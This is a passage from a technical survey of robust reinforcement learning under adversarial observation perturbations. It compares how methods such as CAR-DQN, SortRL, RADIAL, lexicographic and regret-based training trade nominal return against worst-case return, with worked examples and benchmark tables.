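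Reinforcement learning has the same problem if its reward is only the nominal cost with the sign reversed. Venkataraman and Seiler searched for a controller by repeatedly adjusting four parameters to increase the reward. The best controller had a nominal cost about 8 per cent above the optimum and was stable between 96.3 and 101.1 per cent of the expected actuator strength. Randomly varying the actuator strength by up to 40 per cent during training widened the stable range and raised the nominal cost. In Doyle's example, designing the controller for more random noise instead narrows the stable range, so noisy training data is not a substitute for preparing for the specific error.

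The optimal controller in this problem is unique, so any controller with a wider tolerance must have a higher nominal cost, though the example does not show that the difference must be large. In a second test, on a simplified flexible aircraft, Venkataraman and Seiler trained 25 controllers without any perturbations. Their nominal costs were 4 to 18 per cent above the optimum, but the increase in actuator strength they could tolerate ranged from about 1 to 31 per cent. Controllers with similar nominal costs can therefore differ greatly in robustness, and a designer may find a much more robust one with little loss of nominal performance.

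### Policies at a safety limit

Many tasks combine a reward with a safety limit. A delivery robot, for example, might earn reward for speed while keeping its expected number of safety violations within a set limit. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied how policies for these tasks behave when an attacker tampers with their observations. They call a task tempting if some unsafe policy earns more than the best safe one, and they proved that in tempting tasks the best safe policy has as many expected violations as the limit allows.

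Suppose the limit is an average of 10 violations per episode. A safe policy earns 500 with an average of 6 violations, and a tempting one earns 600 with an average of 26. A robot that tosses a weighted coin before each episode and uses the tempting policy 20 per cent of the time averages exactly 10 violations and earns 520. Mixing in a higher-earning policy this way improves any safe policy that averages fewer than 10 violations, so the best policy averages exactly 10. The limit applies to the average over many episodes, so a single episode may have more or fewer violations.

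If a policy is already at the limit, any attack that raises its average number of violations will push it over. To stay within the limit under attack, a robust policy must stay below it when there is no attack, which gives it a lower return than the best safe policy. In a tempting task, this nominal loss is therefore unavoidable whenever the attacker can add violations to every policy that would otherwise be best.

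The argument does not apply if the attacker cannot affect safety. A car with a tamper-proof speedometer can drive exactly at the speed limit even if an attacker falsifies its other readings, as long as speed is the only safety constraint. The argument also does not apply if the policy with the highest return is already safe, because the safety limit then does not restrict the policy. The theorem does not give the size of the reserve, which depends on how many violations the attacker can add.

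The link between reward and safety also gives attackers an unusual option, which is to raise the reward. No safe policy earns more than the best safe one, so an attack that raises that policy's reward necessarily makes it unsafe. Liu and colleagues tested this attack on a simulated car that earns reward for running fast but must stay below a speed limit and between two boundaries. The car's reward rose from 561 to 625, which would look like an improvement to an operator who watched only the reward, but its violation cost rose from 0.2 to 184.

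Liu and colleagues then trained policies against an attacker that tries to cause as many violations as possible. In the Run tasks, the robot has to run fast within the limits just described. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The last column gives the highest violation cost under any of three attacks.

| Task | Unattacked reward, standard → robust | Nominal loss | Violation cost under attack, standard → robust |
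|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 506 | 10% | 184 → 0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 263 | 24% | 79 → 13 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 615 | 12% | 121 → 5 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 270 | 40% | 89 → 9 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 310 | 56% | 29 → 11 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 122 | 35% | 81 → 9 |

On Car-Run, the robust car's return without an attack is 506, about 10 per cent below the standard car's 561. The attack that causes the most violations for the standard car raises the robust car's return to about 550. This brings the robust car most of the way to the standard car's unattacked pace, still with almost no violations. Much of the 10 per cent loss therefore seems to come from a safety margin that the robust car uses under attack.

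The Circle results are harder to interpret. None of the three attacks raised the robust car's reward by more than about 3 points from 270, so we can't tell from the rewards how much of the 177-point loss was a necessary reserve. Some of the loss may come from poor learning. Runs also varied widely on Drone-Circle, where the robust policy's unattacked reward was 310 ± 64.

Another policy for Car-Run suggests that most of the protection is possible with little loss of reward. Liu and colleagues combined the penalty on action changes with the attacker that causes violations. The resulting car earned 552 without an attack, a loss of 1.6 per cent, and its violation cost was at most 3.3 under the same three attacks. Removing the remaining violations reduced the reward by a further 46 points. But the combination was unreliable, and on Ant-Circle the resulting robot earned less than 1 point.

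### A worst-case safety constraint

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds the reserve into the constraint. The method trains a network to estimate the highest violation cost an attacker could cause and requires this estimate to stay below the limit. Like Liang and colleagues' method for reward, it works out which actions an attacker could induce, so it does not have to train an attacker.

Xu and colleagues also make their attacker more realistic by limiting how much the falsification can change from one step to the next. Many earlier attacks choose each falsification independently, so a reported position might jump back and forth between steps. The limit grows over time, so the attacker can start with a small error and build it up gradually. The method also discourages predictable patterns in the reward, because an attacker could learn from them when to attack.

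Xu and colleagues report that, across four tasks, the method reduced violation costs under this attack by a factor of up to 191 and raised reward to as much as 1.34 times that of earlier methods. Both figures are best cases, and a ratio of costs can become very large when the lower cost is close to zero. Neither figure measures nominal loss, because both describe performance under attack.

In theory, replacing the ordinary constraint with a worst-case one can lower the best nominal return but never raise it, because every policy that meets the stricter constraint also meets the ordinary one. The loss could grow if the network overestimates the worst case, because the policy would then keep a larger reserve than it needs. If the network underestimates the worst case, the policy may be unsafe under attack. The published formulas leave some doubt about which error is more likely. They define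 the worst-case cost as the maximum over the actions an attacker could induce, but the training target uses the minimum. This is probably a misprint, but a network trained on the minimum would underestimate the danger.

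## Can a policy be robust without losing nominal return?

A policy can keep its full nominal return under attack if no allowed perturbation changes which action is best. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this and argues that realistic tasks come very close to meeting the condition. If this is right, most of the nominal loss on benchmarks comes from how researchers train robust policies. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory and tests it on simulated robots as well as video games.

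### Perturbations that leave the best action unchanged

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Li and colleagues define the intrinsic neighbourhood of s as the perturbed states that share its best action:

B*(s) = { s′ in B(s) : argmaxₐ Q*(s′, a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s, a) }.

Here argmax means the action with the highest value, or the set of actions that tie for it. Suppose a car should brake whenever the lorry ahead is closer than 35 metres, and the attacker can shift the reading by 2 metres. At a true distance of 30 metres, braking is the best action for every reading from 28 to 32 metres, so B*(s) is the same as B(s). At a true distance of 34 metres, a reading of 36 lies outside B*(s), because the best action at 36 metres is to drive on.

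Now suppose the attacker may report only states in B*(s). The ordinary optimal policy takes the best action for the reported state, which is also the best action for the true state. It therefore behaves as it would without an attack and earns the optimal nominal return. No other policy can earn more under attack, because any policy combined with an attacker is itself a policy over the true states. The ordinary optimal policy is therefore also the optimal robust policy, and its nominal loss is zero.

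This result is compatible with the three-state example that has no optimal robust policy, because the attacker in that example can swap states with different best actions. In 2024, Li and colleagues assumed that B*(s) equals B(s) in every state. In the 2025 version, they replaced this assumption about the task with a restriction on the attacker. The proof is nearly the same, but the limits of the result are clearer in the later version. That version excludes by definition the attacks that make a nominal loss unavoidable, so its practical value depends on how often real attackers can carry out such attacks.

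### Why standard training gives fragile policies

Changing each pixel by one brightness level cuts a standard agent's score on Freeway from 34 to 0, even though a well-trained standard policy should be nearly robust if the ordinary optimal policy is robust. Li and colleagues' explanation is that standard training makes the average error in the value estimates small, but robustness requires the largest error to be small.

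The proof uses a task in which an agent moves left or right along a line from −1 to 1. Moving right from position s earns s, and moving left earns −s. The agent should therefore move right on the positive side and left on the negative side. If each step covers 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the better action is worth about 2 points more than the other, except within 0.1 of the centre, where the difference shrinks to zero.

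Suppose a network's value estimates are exact except in ten intervals, each 0.0001 wide, centred on −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9. Inside these intervals, the network overrates the wrong action by 3 points. The intervals cover 0.05 per cent of the line, and the average error is less than 0.001 points. But every position is within 0.1 of an interval, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can cause a wrong action anywhere.

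A second, hypothetical network has estimates that may be wrong everywhere, but never by more than 0.1 points. Its average error could be over 100 times larger than the first network's. But these errors can reverse the ranking of the two actions only where their values differ by less than 0.2, which happens within about 0.01 of the centre. The same attacker can therefore cause a wrong action only within about 0.11 of the centre.

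Li and colleagues prove for their task that a small average error (1-norm) can leave every state open to attack, and the same holds for the average squared error. If the largest error (infinity-norm) is small, only states in a strip around the centre, about twice as wide as the budget, are open to attack. The proof shows that a network with such isolated errors can exist, but not that training tends to produce one. The collapse of standard agents under attack is consistent with isolated errors but could have other causes.

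Q* is unknown, so training cannot directly measure the value error, which is the difference between the network's estimate and Q*. Training reduces the Bellman error instead. This is the difference between the estimate for an action and the action's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Li and colleagues show that keeping the largest Bellman error small also keeps the largest value error small. At a discount factor of 0.99, the standard bound on the value error is 100 times the largest Bellman error. To guarantee value errors below 0.1, the network would need Bellman errors below 0.001 everywhere, which is hard to achieve.

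### CAR-DQN and CAR-PPO

Li and colleagues' training methods approximate this target. For each recorded step, CAR-DQN (CAR stands for "consistent adversarial robust") calculates the usual training target from the true observations. It then searches for the allowed perturbation that moves the network's estimate furthest from that target, and trains the network to reduce this error. Samples with larger errors get more weight, and a coefficient λ controls how much more. At λ = 0 only the worst sample in each batch counts, and at λ = ∞ all samples count equally.

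CAR-PPO applies the same idea to the policy. It looks for the perturbed observation that most worsens PPO's training objective at each step, gives more weight to the worst samples, and adds the result to the ordinary PPO loss.

The table shows CAR-DQN on the four video games and CAR-PPO on the four simulated robots. The last column gives the lowest score under any attack tried at the stated ε.

| Task and ε | Nominal return, standard → CAR | Nominal loss | Attacked return, standard → CAR |
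|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 1/255 | 21 → 21 | 0 | −21 → 21 |
| Freeway, 1/255 | 33.9 → 33.2 | 0.7 (2%) | 0 → 33.2 |
| Bank Heist, 1/255 | 1,317 → 1,350 | −32 (−2%) | 0 → 1,347 |
| RoadRunner, 1/255 | 41,492 → 49,398 | −7,906 (−19%) | 0 → 47,526 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,081 → 3,711 | −630 (−20%) | 79 → 1,652 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,622 → 4,755 | −133 (−3%) | 336 → 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,048 → 5,053 | −5 (0%) | −213 → 4,860 |
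| Ant, 0.15 | 5,381 → 5,029 | 352 (7%) | −3,107 → 3,099 |

These results are strong, especially on HalfCheetah, where earlier robust policies often lost a lot of nominal return. But the HalfCheetah baseline has only a modest return. CAR-PPO's nominal return there is 29 per cent lower than that of Zhang and colleagues' standard PPO policy from 2021. CAR-PPO is about as robust as their alternating policy with memory, but its nominal return is about 1,100 points lower.

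The 19 per cent gain on RoadRunner may come partly from longer training. The robust agents started from a standard agent already trained for 6 million steps, and then trained for another 4.5 million. The standard score seems to come from that starting agent. If so, training the standard agent for another 4.5 million steps without attacks would show how much of the gain comes from CAR-DQN.

CAR-PPO is also sensitive to λ. On HalfCheetah, its nominal return was 4,751 at λ = 10, 3,291 at λ = 100 and 5,053 at λ = 1,000. Choosing the middle setting would have meant a nominal loss of 35 per cent. On Walker2d, the middle setting was the best, and the other two scored 3,247 and 3,400. Since the scores do not rise or fall steadily with λ, variation between training runs may explain part of the difference.

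The video-game scores under attack may be too optimistic, because Li and colleagues used two gradient-based attacks and no learned attacker. They also calculated that CAR-DQN's action was provably safe from any allowed perturbation in at least 97 per cent of frames on three games, but in only 76 per cent on RoadRunner.

### Does the largest error explain the improvement?

To test the theory, Li and colleagues compared CAR-DQN with agents that minimised the average error or the average squared error. Those agents scored well without an attack, but their scores mostly collapsed under one. They apparently trained without perturbed observations, though, so the comparison changes both the error measure and the use of perturbations. Varying λ is a better test because every version of CAR-DQN searches for the worst perturbation. The table gives results for RoadRunner at ε = 1/255.

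| Training | Nominal return | Return under gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, no search for perturbations | 43,795 | 0 |
| Worst perturbation of each sample, equal weights (λ = ∞) | 40,890 | 36,760 |
| Worst perturbation, more weight on large errors (λ = 1) | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| Worst perturbation, only the worst sample counts (λ = 0) | 25,160 | 24,540 |

Most of the protection came from the search for perturbations, which many earlier methods also use. Giving more weight to large errors then added about 8,600 points of nominal return and 11,500 points under attack. The CAR version with λ = 0, which is closest to minimising the largest error, did worst of the three. Li and colleagues attribute this to learning from too few samples.

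Training alone can also change nominal return substantially. The last two rows of the comparison use the same game, budget and method, yet their nominal returns differ by almost half. The effect of λ was much smaller on the other three games.

### How rare are the exceptional states?

The theorem fails in states where B(s) is larger than B*(s). Li and colleagues prove that these states all lie within ε of a tie between best actions or a sudden jump in Q*. They argue that such states take up a volume of about εᵈ, where d is the number of readings, which is tiny when ε is small and d is large. But their proof of this formula covers only tasks with continuous values and a finite number of tied states. For complex tasks in general, they treat the set of ties as empty.

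That is probably wrong for continuous tasks. If steering left is best in one place and steering right in another, and the values change smoothly in between, the two actions must tie somewhere. In two dimensions, the ties usually form a line rather than isolated points. On a unit square, the states within 0.01 of a line down the middle take up 2 per cent of the area, while those within 0.01 of a single point take up about 0.03 per cent. The volume of exceptional states therefore usually shrinks in proportion to ε, however many readings there are.

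With many readings, the share of exceptional states can be large. For example, the observations could be images of 84 by 84 random pixels, with the best action depending on whether the average brightness is above one half. The averages cluster tightly around one half, so an attacker who changes each pixel by one level can reverse the best action for about 75 per cent of the images. Real tasks are not like this, but the example shows that a small budget alone does not make exceptional states rare.

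A simpler argument supports Li and colleagues' conclusion for Atari games. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most one brightness level, they can make two frames look identical only if the frames differ by at most two levels at every pixel. Moving a car or a ball usually changes some pixels by much more than that, so a policy could in principle work out the true frame and lose nothing. Li and colleagues also publish perturbed frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner that plainly show the same situations as the originals.

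Their other evidence is that CAR-DQN scores almost the same with and without an attack throughout training. This shows that the robustness gap is small, but not that the policy is optimal.

The theorem applies less well to robots because it assumes a finite list of actions, whereas a simulated robot can apply any force within its limits. The best force usually changes slightly with posture, so hardly any two states share exactly the same best action. A slightly wrong force may do little harm, but the theorem does not cover this case. The CAR-PPO results on robots are therefore experimental evidence rather than an application of the theorem.

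### Can an attacker exploit rare states?

An attacker cannot steer a perfectly optimal policy into an exceptional state, because no allowed perturbation changes the policy's actions outside those states. The attacker has to wait until the task leads to one. A trained network also makes errors in other states, and an attacker could use those errors to steer it into an exceptional one.

Some tasks lead a policy into states where the best action switches. For example, a car that keeps to the centre of its lane spends most of its time near the point where the best action changes between steering left and steering right.

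The task on the line shows how much damage an attacker can do in such a place. Suppose the agent starts at 0.05 and the budget is 0.1. The attacker reports −0.05, so the agent moves left to −0.05. The attacker then reports 0.05, and the agent moves back. Repeating this forever reduces the return from 95 to −5. Each wrong move alone lowers the return by only about 1 point, but the attacker can cause one at every step. If the agent starts at 0.25, the same attacker can do nothing. The attacker can cause a wrong action on only 10 per cent of the line.

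A policy that ignored its readings and always moved right would avoid the trap. It would earn at least 80 from any starting point, with or without an attack, but its nominal loss could be as high as 20. An agent with memory can do better by choosing a direction from its first reading and keeping to it. Without an attack, it earns the optimal return from every starting point, and under attack it loses at most about 2 points. As in the three-state example, memory removes all or nearly all of the nominal loss.

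### Larger budgets and hidden objects

A larger ε creates more exceptional states. On the line, a budget of 1 would let the attacker cause a wrong action at every position. Suppose a car in a video game is 100 brightness levels lighter than the road. An attacker with a budget of 50 levels could make the car and an empty stretch of road the same grey, and no policy could tell them apart from that frame alone.

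The usual test budgets of 1 to 5 brightness levels are far below this. Raising the training budget from 1/255 to 5/255 still reduced nominal return on RoadRunner by 14 per cent for CAR-DQN (from 49,398 to 42,545) and by 24 per cent for RADIAL (from 46,224 to 35,160). A change of five brightness levels should hardly ever hide an object, so returns more likely fell because training became harder.

A physical patch, such as a sticker or dirt on the lens, changes only some of the pixels but can change them by any amount. The argument from small volumes does not apply here, because it holds only when the change to every reading is small. If the patch covers a pedestrian, the camera image may look the same as one of an empty road, where the best action is different. Earlier images or a second sensor might still reveal the pedestrian.

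### Network architecture

If the attacker cannot disguise the true state, any loss of nominal return must have another cause, and the network is one possible cause. An ordinary network can amplify a small change in its input, so training has to suppress this. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) instead presents SortRL, a method that uses a network that cannot amplify changes.

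Each unit in a SortRL layer adds an adjustable offset to every input and takes the absolute values. It then sorts these from largest to smallest and takes their weighted sum, with fixed weights of 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. The weights never add up to more than 1, so the unit is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that changing every input by at most ε changes the output by at most ε.

This makes it easy to check whether an action is safe. An allowed attack can lower the best action's score and raise the runner-up's by at most ε each, so it can't change the choice if the best action leads by more than 2ε. On a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, a lead of 0.02 protects against changes of up to about two and a half brightness levels per pixel.

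SortRL first records 100,000 observations, and the actions chosen, while a standard policy plays the game without an attacker. It then trains a network to imitate those choices with a sufficient margin over the other actions. On Freeway, Bank Heist and RoadRunner, the network's nominal return was within 1 per cent of the standard agent's. Under a gradient attack with a budget of 5/255, it scored 33.9, 1,318 and 40,905 respectively, while the standard agent scored 0 on all three games.

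On Jumper, a platform game with randomly generated levels, standard PPO scored 8.69 on the training levels and RADIAL scored 6.59, a loss of 24 per cent. SortRL scored 9.10 with and without an attack, so RADIAL's loss was avoidable on this game. But SortRL lost a little nominal return on two simple control tasks, MountainCar and LunarLander. Nie and colleagues suspect that training for a larger lead limits what the network can represent.

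These results do not show that the architecture is responsible, because SortRL also changes the training method and the loss function. Training an ordinary network with the same imitation data and loss would help separate the effects. Network size is another possible factor, but its effect was mixed in the robot-learning tests. SortRL works only with a small set of discrete actions, so it cannot be applied directly to Ant or HalfCheetah.

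### Other causes in training

Loose bounds on the network's outputs are another suspected cause of nominal loss. CAR-DQN allows a fairly direct test, because Li and colleagues trained one version with guaranteed upper bounds and another with a gradient search. The first version had a nominal return of 33.2 on Freeway, 1,350 on Bank Heist and 49,398 on RoadRunner, compared with 34.0, 1,307 and 49,700 for the second. The bounds had no consistent effect at this budget, although other training settings also differed between the versions. They could still matter at larger budgets, where they are usually looser.

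The strictness of the robustness requirement has a much clearer effect. RADIAL has a setting for how far the preferred action must stay ahead of the others under attack. On RoadRunner, Li and colleagues obtained nominal returns of 14,678, 46,224 and 3,992 with settings of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The strictest agent also scored exactly 3,992 under every attack, so it had probably stopped responding to the screen. A poorly chosen setting can therefore reduce nominal return by more than 90 per cent on a game where almost no loss is necessary.

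Li and colleagues also point out that RADIAL treats the action the network currently prefers as the correct one. If that action is wrong, robust training can make the mistake harder to unlearn. RADIAL's nominal return on RoadRunner fell during training, while CAR-DQN's rose steadily. This fits their explanation, but the two methods differ in other ways.

No experiment has yet isolated the effect of instability in alternating training. Zhang and colleagues got better results on Ant in 2021 when they added a memory and the penalty, but this does not show whether the changing attacker caused the earlier failure. A direct test would train the same policy twice, once against the learned attacker and once against a fixed collection of earlier attackers.

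A policy that acts on false readings while learning may also lose nominal return because it never discovers the most rewarding behaviour. Nakanishi and colleagues came closest to testing this when they varied how much of the training experience the attacker disturbed. More disturbance reduced nominal return on HalfCheetah but not on Ant. Disturbed experience also teaches the policy to withstand attacks, so the drop on HalfCheetah may not be due to poor exploration. Training a robust policy on experience collected by an undisturbed one would separate the two effects. SortRL already learns this way, but with a different network and loss.

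## How can nominal and adversarial objectives be mixed, and what weight is right?

Ordinary training ignores attacks, and max-min training ignores nominal return. One compromise is to maximise a weighted average of the two:

(1 − κ) × nominal return + κ × worst-case return.

Setting κ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives the max-min objective. In between, the formula equals the policy's average return if the worst attack hits a fraction κ of episodes and the rest are clean. But most training methods maximise something else, so their weights have other meanings.

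### A weight or a minimum

In the obstacle example, a car that trusts its sensor with probability q earns 2 + 8q unattacked and 2 − 12q under attack. The weighted average is

2 + (8 − 20κ)q.

When κ is below 0.4, the car should always trust its sensor, and when κ is above 0.4, it should always stop. At 0.4, every value of q is equally good. There is no weight at which an intermediate q is the only best choice, because trusting the sensor more always trades worst-case return for nominal return at the same rate.

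A constraint gives the designer finer control. If the nominal return must be at least 8, q must be at least 0.75. The worst-case return falls as q rises, so the best choice is q = 0.75, with a worst-case return of −7. The designer can instead require a worst-case return of at least −1, which gives q = 0.25 and a nominal return of 4.

Choosing by weighted score can also exclude a useful policy when the designer has only a few to choose from. Suppose three finished policies have nominal and worst-case returns of 10 and −10, 7 and −6, and 2 and 2. No value of κ selects the second policy. At κ = 0.4, for instance, it scores 1.8 while the other two score 2. But if the car must earn at least 7 when nobody attacks, the second policy is the best choice, because the third earns too little and the first has a lower worst-case return.

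### Why a penalty weight means something else

The penalty that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 subtracts w times the change in action probabilities from the nominal return. To compare w with κ, it helps to rewrite the weighted average as

nominal return − κ × (nominal return − worst-case return).

The term in brackets is the robustness gap, which Zhang and colleagues proved is at most a constant times the largest change in action probabilities. The bound is exact for the single obstacle, where the gap is 20q and the change is q, so a penalty weight of 8 has the same effect as κ = 0.4.

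The weighted average and the penalty no longer match if a collision loses 1,000 points instead of 10. The gap is then 1,010q, and the weighted average favours stopping once κ exceeds 0.8 per cent. The penalty still favours trusting the sensor until w reaches 8, because the nominal return and the change in action are the same as before. With w at 5, the car therefore always trusts its sensor, whether a collision loses 10 points or 1,000.

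On long tasks, the theorem is too loose to convert one weight into the other, so researchers choose w by trial and error. The value they choose has no fixed relation to how often they expect an attack.

### RADIAL's adversarial loss

Oikarinen and colleagues train RADIAL on a weighted sum of the ordinary training loss and an adversarial loss. Their κ is the weight on the ordinary loss. The weights below are for the adversarial loss, so they equal 1 − κ.

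For video games, RADIAL calculates the range of values that the network could give each action under an allowed perturbation. The bottom of the chosen action's range should be above the top of every other action's range by at least half the normal difference between the two actions' values. The loss is any shortfall multiplied by that normal difference. Suppose braking is worth 10, driving on is worth 6, and a perturbation can move each value by 1.5. Braking could fall to 8.5 and driving on could rise to 7.5, so the lead is 1 but should be at least 2. The shortfall of 1, times the difference of 4, gives a loss of 4. If changing lanes is worth 9.8, its range overlaps heavily with braking's, but the loss is only 0.58 because confusing the two does little harm. Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changes in action probabilities does not depend on how much harm the confusion would do.

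A robot can apply infinitely many forces, so its actions can't be compared in this way. RADIAL instead recalculates the ordinary PPO loss with pessimistic probabilities, using the lowest possible probability for an action that turned out well and the highest for one that turned out badly. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), the released code uses a different formula from the published one. The two should give the same result if the bounds are valid, since both use the same pessimistic probability. More importantly, the 2026 implementation makes mixing with the ordinary loss optional, so two policies labelled RADIAL may have been trained with very different weights on nominal performance.

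Oikarinen and colleagues gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.2 for DQN on Atari games and 0.5 for the simulated robots. They chose the Atari weight from six values between 0.02 and 0.5, based on results on Pong. Pong is a poor game for this choice because it cannot reveal a small loss of nominal return. Both parts of the weighted sum are training errors rather than returns, and their relative sizes change as the agent learns, so a weight of 0.2 does not mean that attacks make up 20 per cent of experience.

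RADIAL used a weight of 0.5 on three games with randomly generated levels, without testing other weights. It lost 7 per cent of nominal return on Fruitbot's training levels and 14 per cent on CoinRun's. Across each game's full range of levels, however, the robust and standard agents had nearly identical scores, 26.1 on Fruitbot and 6.7 on CoinRun. The standard agent's advantage on the training levels may therefore have come partly from memorising them. On Jumper, the third game, the robust agent still lost 9 per cent across all levels.

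The required lead between actions also matters. On RoadRunner, Oikarinen and colleagues' results were as sensitive to it as Li and colleagues' later results, and the score under attack rose and fell with the nominal score. A stricter requirement therefore does not always raise one score while lowering the other.

### Nominal return first, robustness second

A lexicographic method ranks its objectives instead of weighting them. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) first requires the nominal return to be within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable. Among the policies that qualify, it looks for the one that loses the least return when noise corrupts its observations. In the obstacle example, the method again gives q = 0.75 with a tolerance of 2 points.

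The noise here is random. T(y|x) is the probability of observing y when the true state is x, and the designer need not know T during training. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call a policy maximally robust if the noise does not lower its return at all. They prove that three kinds of policy qualify, each a special case of the next:

- A constant policy has the same action probabilities for every observation, like the car that always stops. It withstands any noise.
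- A fixed-point policy has action probabilities that stay the same after averaging over the noise. An example is a car that reacts in the same way to all readings that the noise can confuse.
- A zero-disadvantage policy may act differently because of noise, but loses no value on average in any state. A car that swerves right instead of left loses nothing if both sides are clear.

A useless policy can therefore be maximally robust. Putting nominal return first rules such policies out, unless the task itself makes them nearly optimal.

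In training, the algorithm reduces the squared difference between the policy's action probabilities at the true state and at a randomly perturbed one. It also adjusts the weight on nominal return automatically, raising it when the return falls below the permitted minimum. For the obstacle with swapped readings, the squared difference is q². Maximising λ(2 + 8q) − q² gives q = 4λ as long as λ is at most 0.25, so a weight of about 0.19 gives q = 0.75. Because of the square, each further increase in trust in the sensor adds a larger penalty than the last, so a weight can produce a compromise here, which it could not do with the simple average.

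Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that if the original learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy, their version converges to a policy with the smallest squared difference among those within the tolerance. The proof requires, among other things, that the policy keeps visiting every state. If the original algorithm finds only a local optimum, the tolerance is measured from that optimum, which may be far below the best possible return. The guarantee does not directly cover return under attack.

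The method was tested in small grid worlds where the agent must reach a target without touching lava or moving obstacles. The agent was meant to keep at least 99 per cent of its best return. Each score is the median of ten training runs, and the noisy columns use uniform random noise.

| Task | Standard PPO, clean → noisy | Lexicographic PPO, clean → noisy | Action-change penalty, clean → noisy |
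|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 0.95 → 0.80 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| LavaCrossing | 0.95 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.88 → 0.64 |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.91 → 0.23 | 0.91 → 0.77 | 0.91 → 0.45 |

The loss of 0.02 on LavaCrossing is about 2 per cent, slightly more than the intended tolerance but well within the variation between runs. The lexicographic agents in the table trained with the same kind of noise as in the test. An agent that trained with Gaussian noise instead scored only 0.61 on DynamicObstacles under uniform noise. No attacker chose the errors in any of these tests, so the results do not show how the method would perform against an attacker.

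### Training to reduce regret

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023) argue in *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that max-min training is often too conservative to be useful. They instead minimise regret, which they define as a policy's value without an attack minus its value with one. This is another name for the robustness gap, and it differs from regret in decision theory, which usually compares a choice with the best alternative.

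Calculating the largest regret would require a search over all attackers. Belaire and colleagues approximate it by adding up, step by step, the quantity

R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a),

where z is the observed state, a is the action and N(z) is the set of true states that could lie behind the observation. For the obstacle, driving has a regret of 10 − (−10) = 20 and stopping has a regret of 0. Minimising regret alone therefore stops the car, just as the max-min objective does. It can even be more cautious. If stopping cost 15 points, its regret would still be 0, although driving could never cost more than 10.

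Belaire and colleagues recognise that regret can lower nominal return and add a correction to the version for discrete actions. After training one network for value and another for regret, they train a third to choose between the two networks' preferred actions, using the score

value − β × regret.

In the obstacle example, driving scores 10 − 20β and stopping scores 2, so the better choice changes from driving to stopping at β = 0.4. The threshold for κ is the same, because subtracting β times the exact gap is equivalent to giving the worst case a weight of β. On longer tasks, the approximate regret can differ from the true gap, and when it does, β is no longer the weight on the worst case.

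On a simulated motorway, an attacker learned to misreport the position of a nearby vehicle. The regret-based DQN agent scored 24.9 unattacked and 22.7 under this attack, while a standard DQN agent scored 24.9 and 3.7. The standard agent was a weak baseline for measuring lost nominal return, since RADIAL scored 28.6 unattacked, though only 2.4 under attack. The regret-based result is more impressive because the attacker could shift reported positions about 20 per cent further than the method had allowed for in training.

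On HalfCheetah, the regret-based PPO policy scored 4,426 without an attack, 20 per cent less than standard PPO, so using regret does not remove the nominal loss either. The approximation also works badly when rewards are rare. In Pong, most actions bring no immediate reward in any nearby state, so their immediate regret is zero even when a mistake will lose the rally. The regret-based DQN agent scored 14 under a gradient attack, while RADIAL scored the maximum of 21.

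### Weakening the attacker

Another way to moderate the objective is to make extreme perturbations expensive for the attacker. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, start from the noise p that the designer expects in normal use. The attacker tries to lower the policy's value but pays a price for departing from p. The resulting attack is

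ν(o|s) ∝ p(o|s) × exp(−Q(o)/α),

where Q(o) is the value of the true state s when the policy acts on the false observation o. A high temperature α leaves ordinary noise, and a temperature close to zero gives the worst case.

Suppose ordinary noise swaps the obstacle readings 10 per cent of the time. Against a car that always trusts its sensor, the attacker swaps them 23 per cent of the time at α = 20, 45 per cent at α = 10 and 94 per cent at α = 4. α is measured in reward points, so if all rewards are multiplied by ten, α must be too to keep the attacker the same.

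A second version applies the worst perturbation with a set probability at each step and random noise otherwise. This resembles the weighted average, but the mixing happens within each episode. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a probability of 1 per cent means about ten worst-case perturbations, and almost every episode contains at least one. In the weighted average, a κ of 1 per cent would leave 99 episodes in 100 without any. Nakanishi and colleagues raised the probability from 0 to 0.8 or 1 during training, so their policies finished training under nearly constant attack.

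On HalfCheetah, training with a temperature of 2,048 instead of 4 raised the unattacked score but reduced protection against strong attacks. The penalty on action changes showed a similar trade-off, so Nakanishi and colleagues tuned its weight until the penalised policies matched their own policies' unattacked scores. This is fairer than comparing the methods at whatever weights their inventors chose. With unattacked scores matched, the second version withstood strong attacks as well as or better than the penalised policies on HalfCheetah and Ant, but slightly less well on Walker2d.

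### How often must attacks happen?

Once the policies are trained, the designer can compare them from their returns alone, without knowing what their training weights meant, by calculating the break-even attack frequency used earlier for the benchmark results. This is the nominal loss divided by the sum of the nominal loss and the gain under attack. For the obstacle, it is 8/(8 + 12) = 0.4, the value of κ at which the preferred policy changes.

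Oikarinen and colleagues measured three policies on HalfCheetah at several attack budgets, which makes their results a good test case. The attack searches for the perturbation that changes the policy's action most.

| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5,566 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
| RADIAL | 4,724 | 4,480 | 4,009 |
| Action-change penalty | 4,175 | 4,179 | 4,173 |

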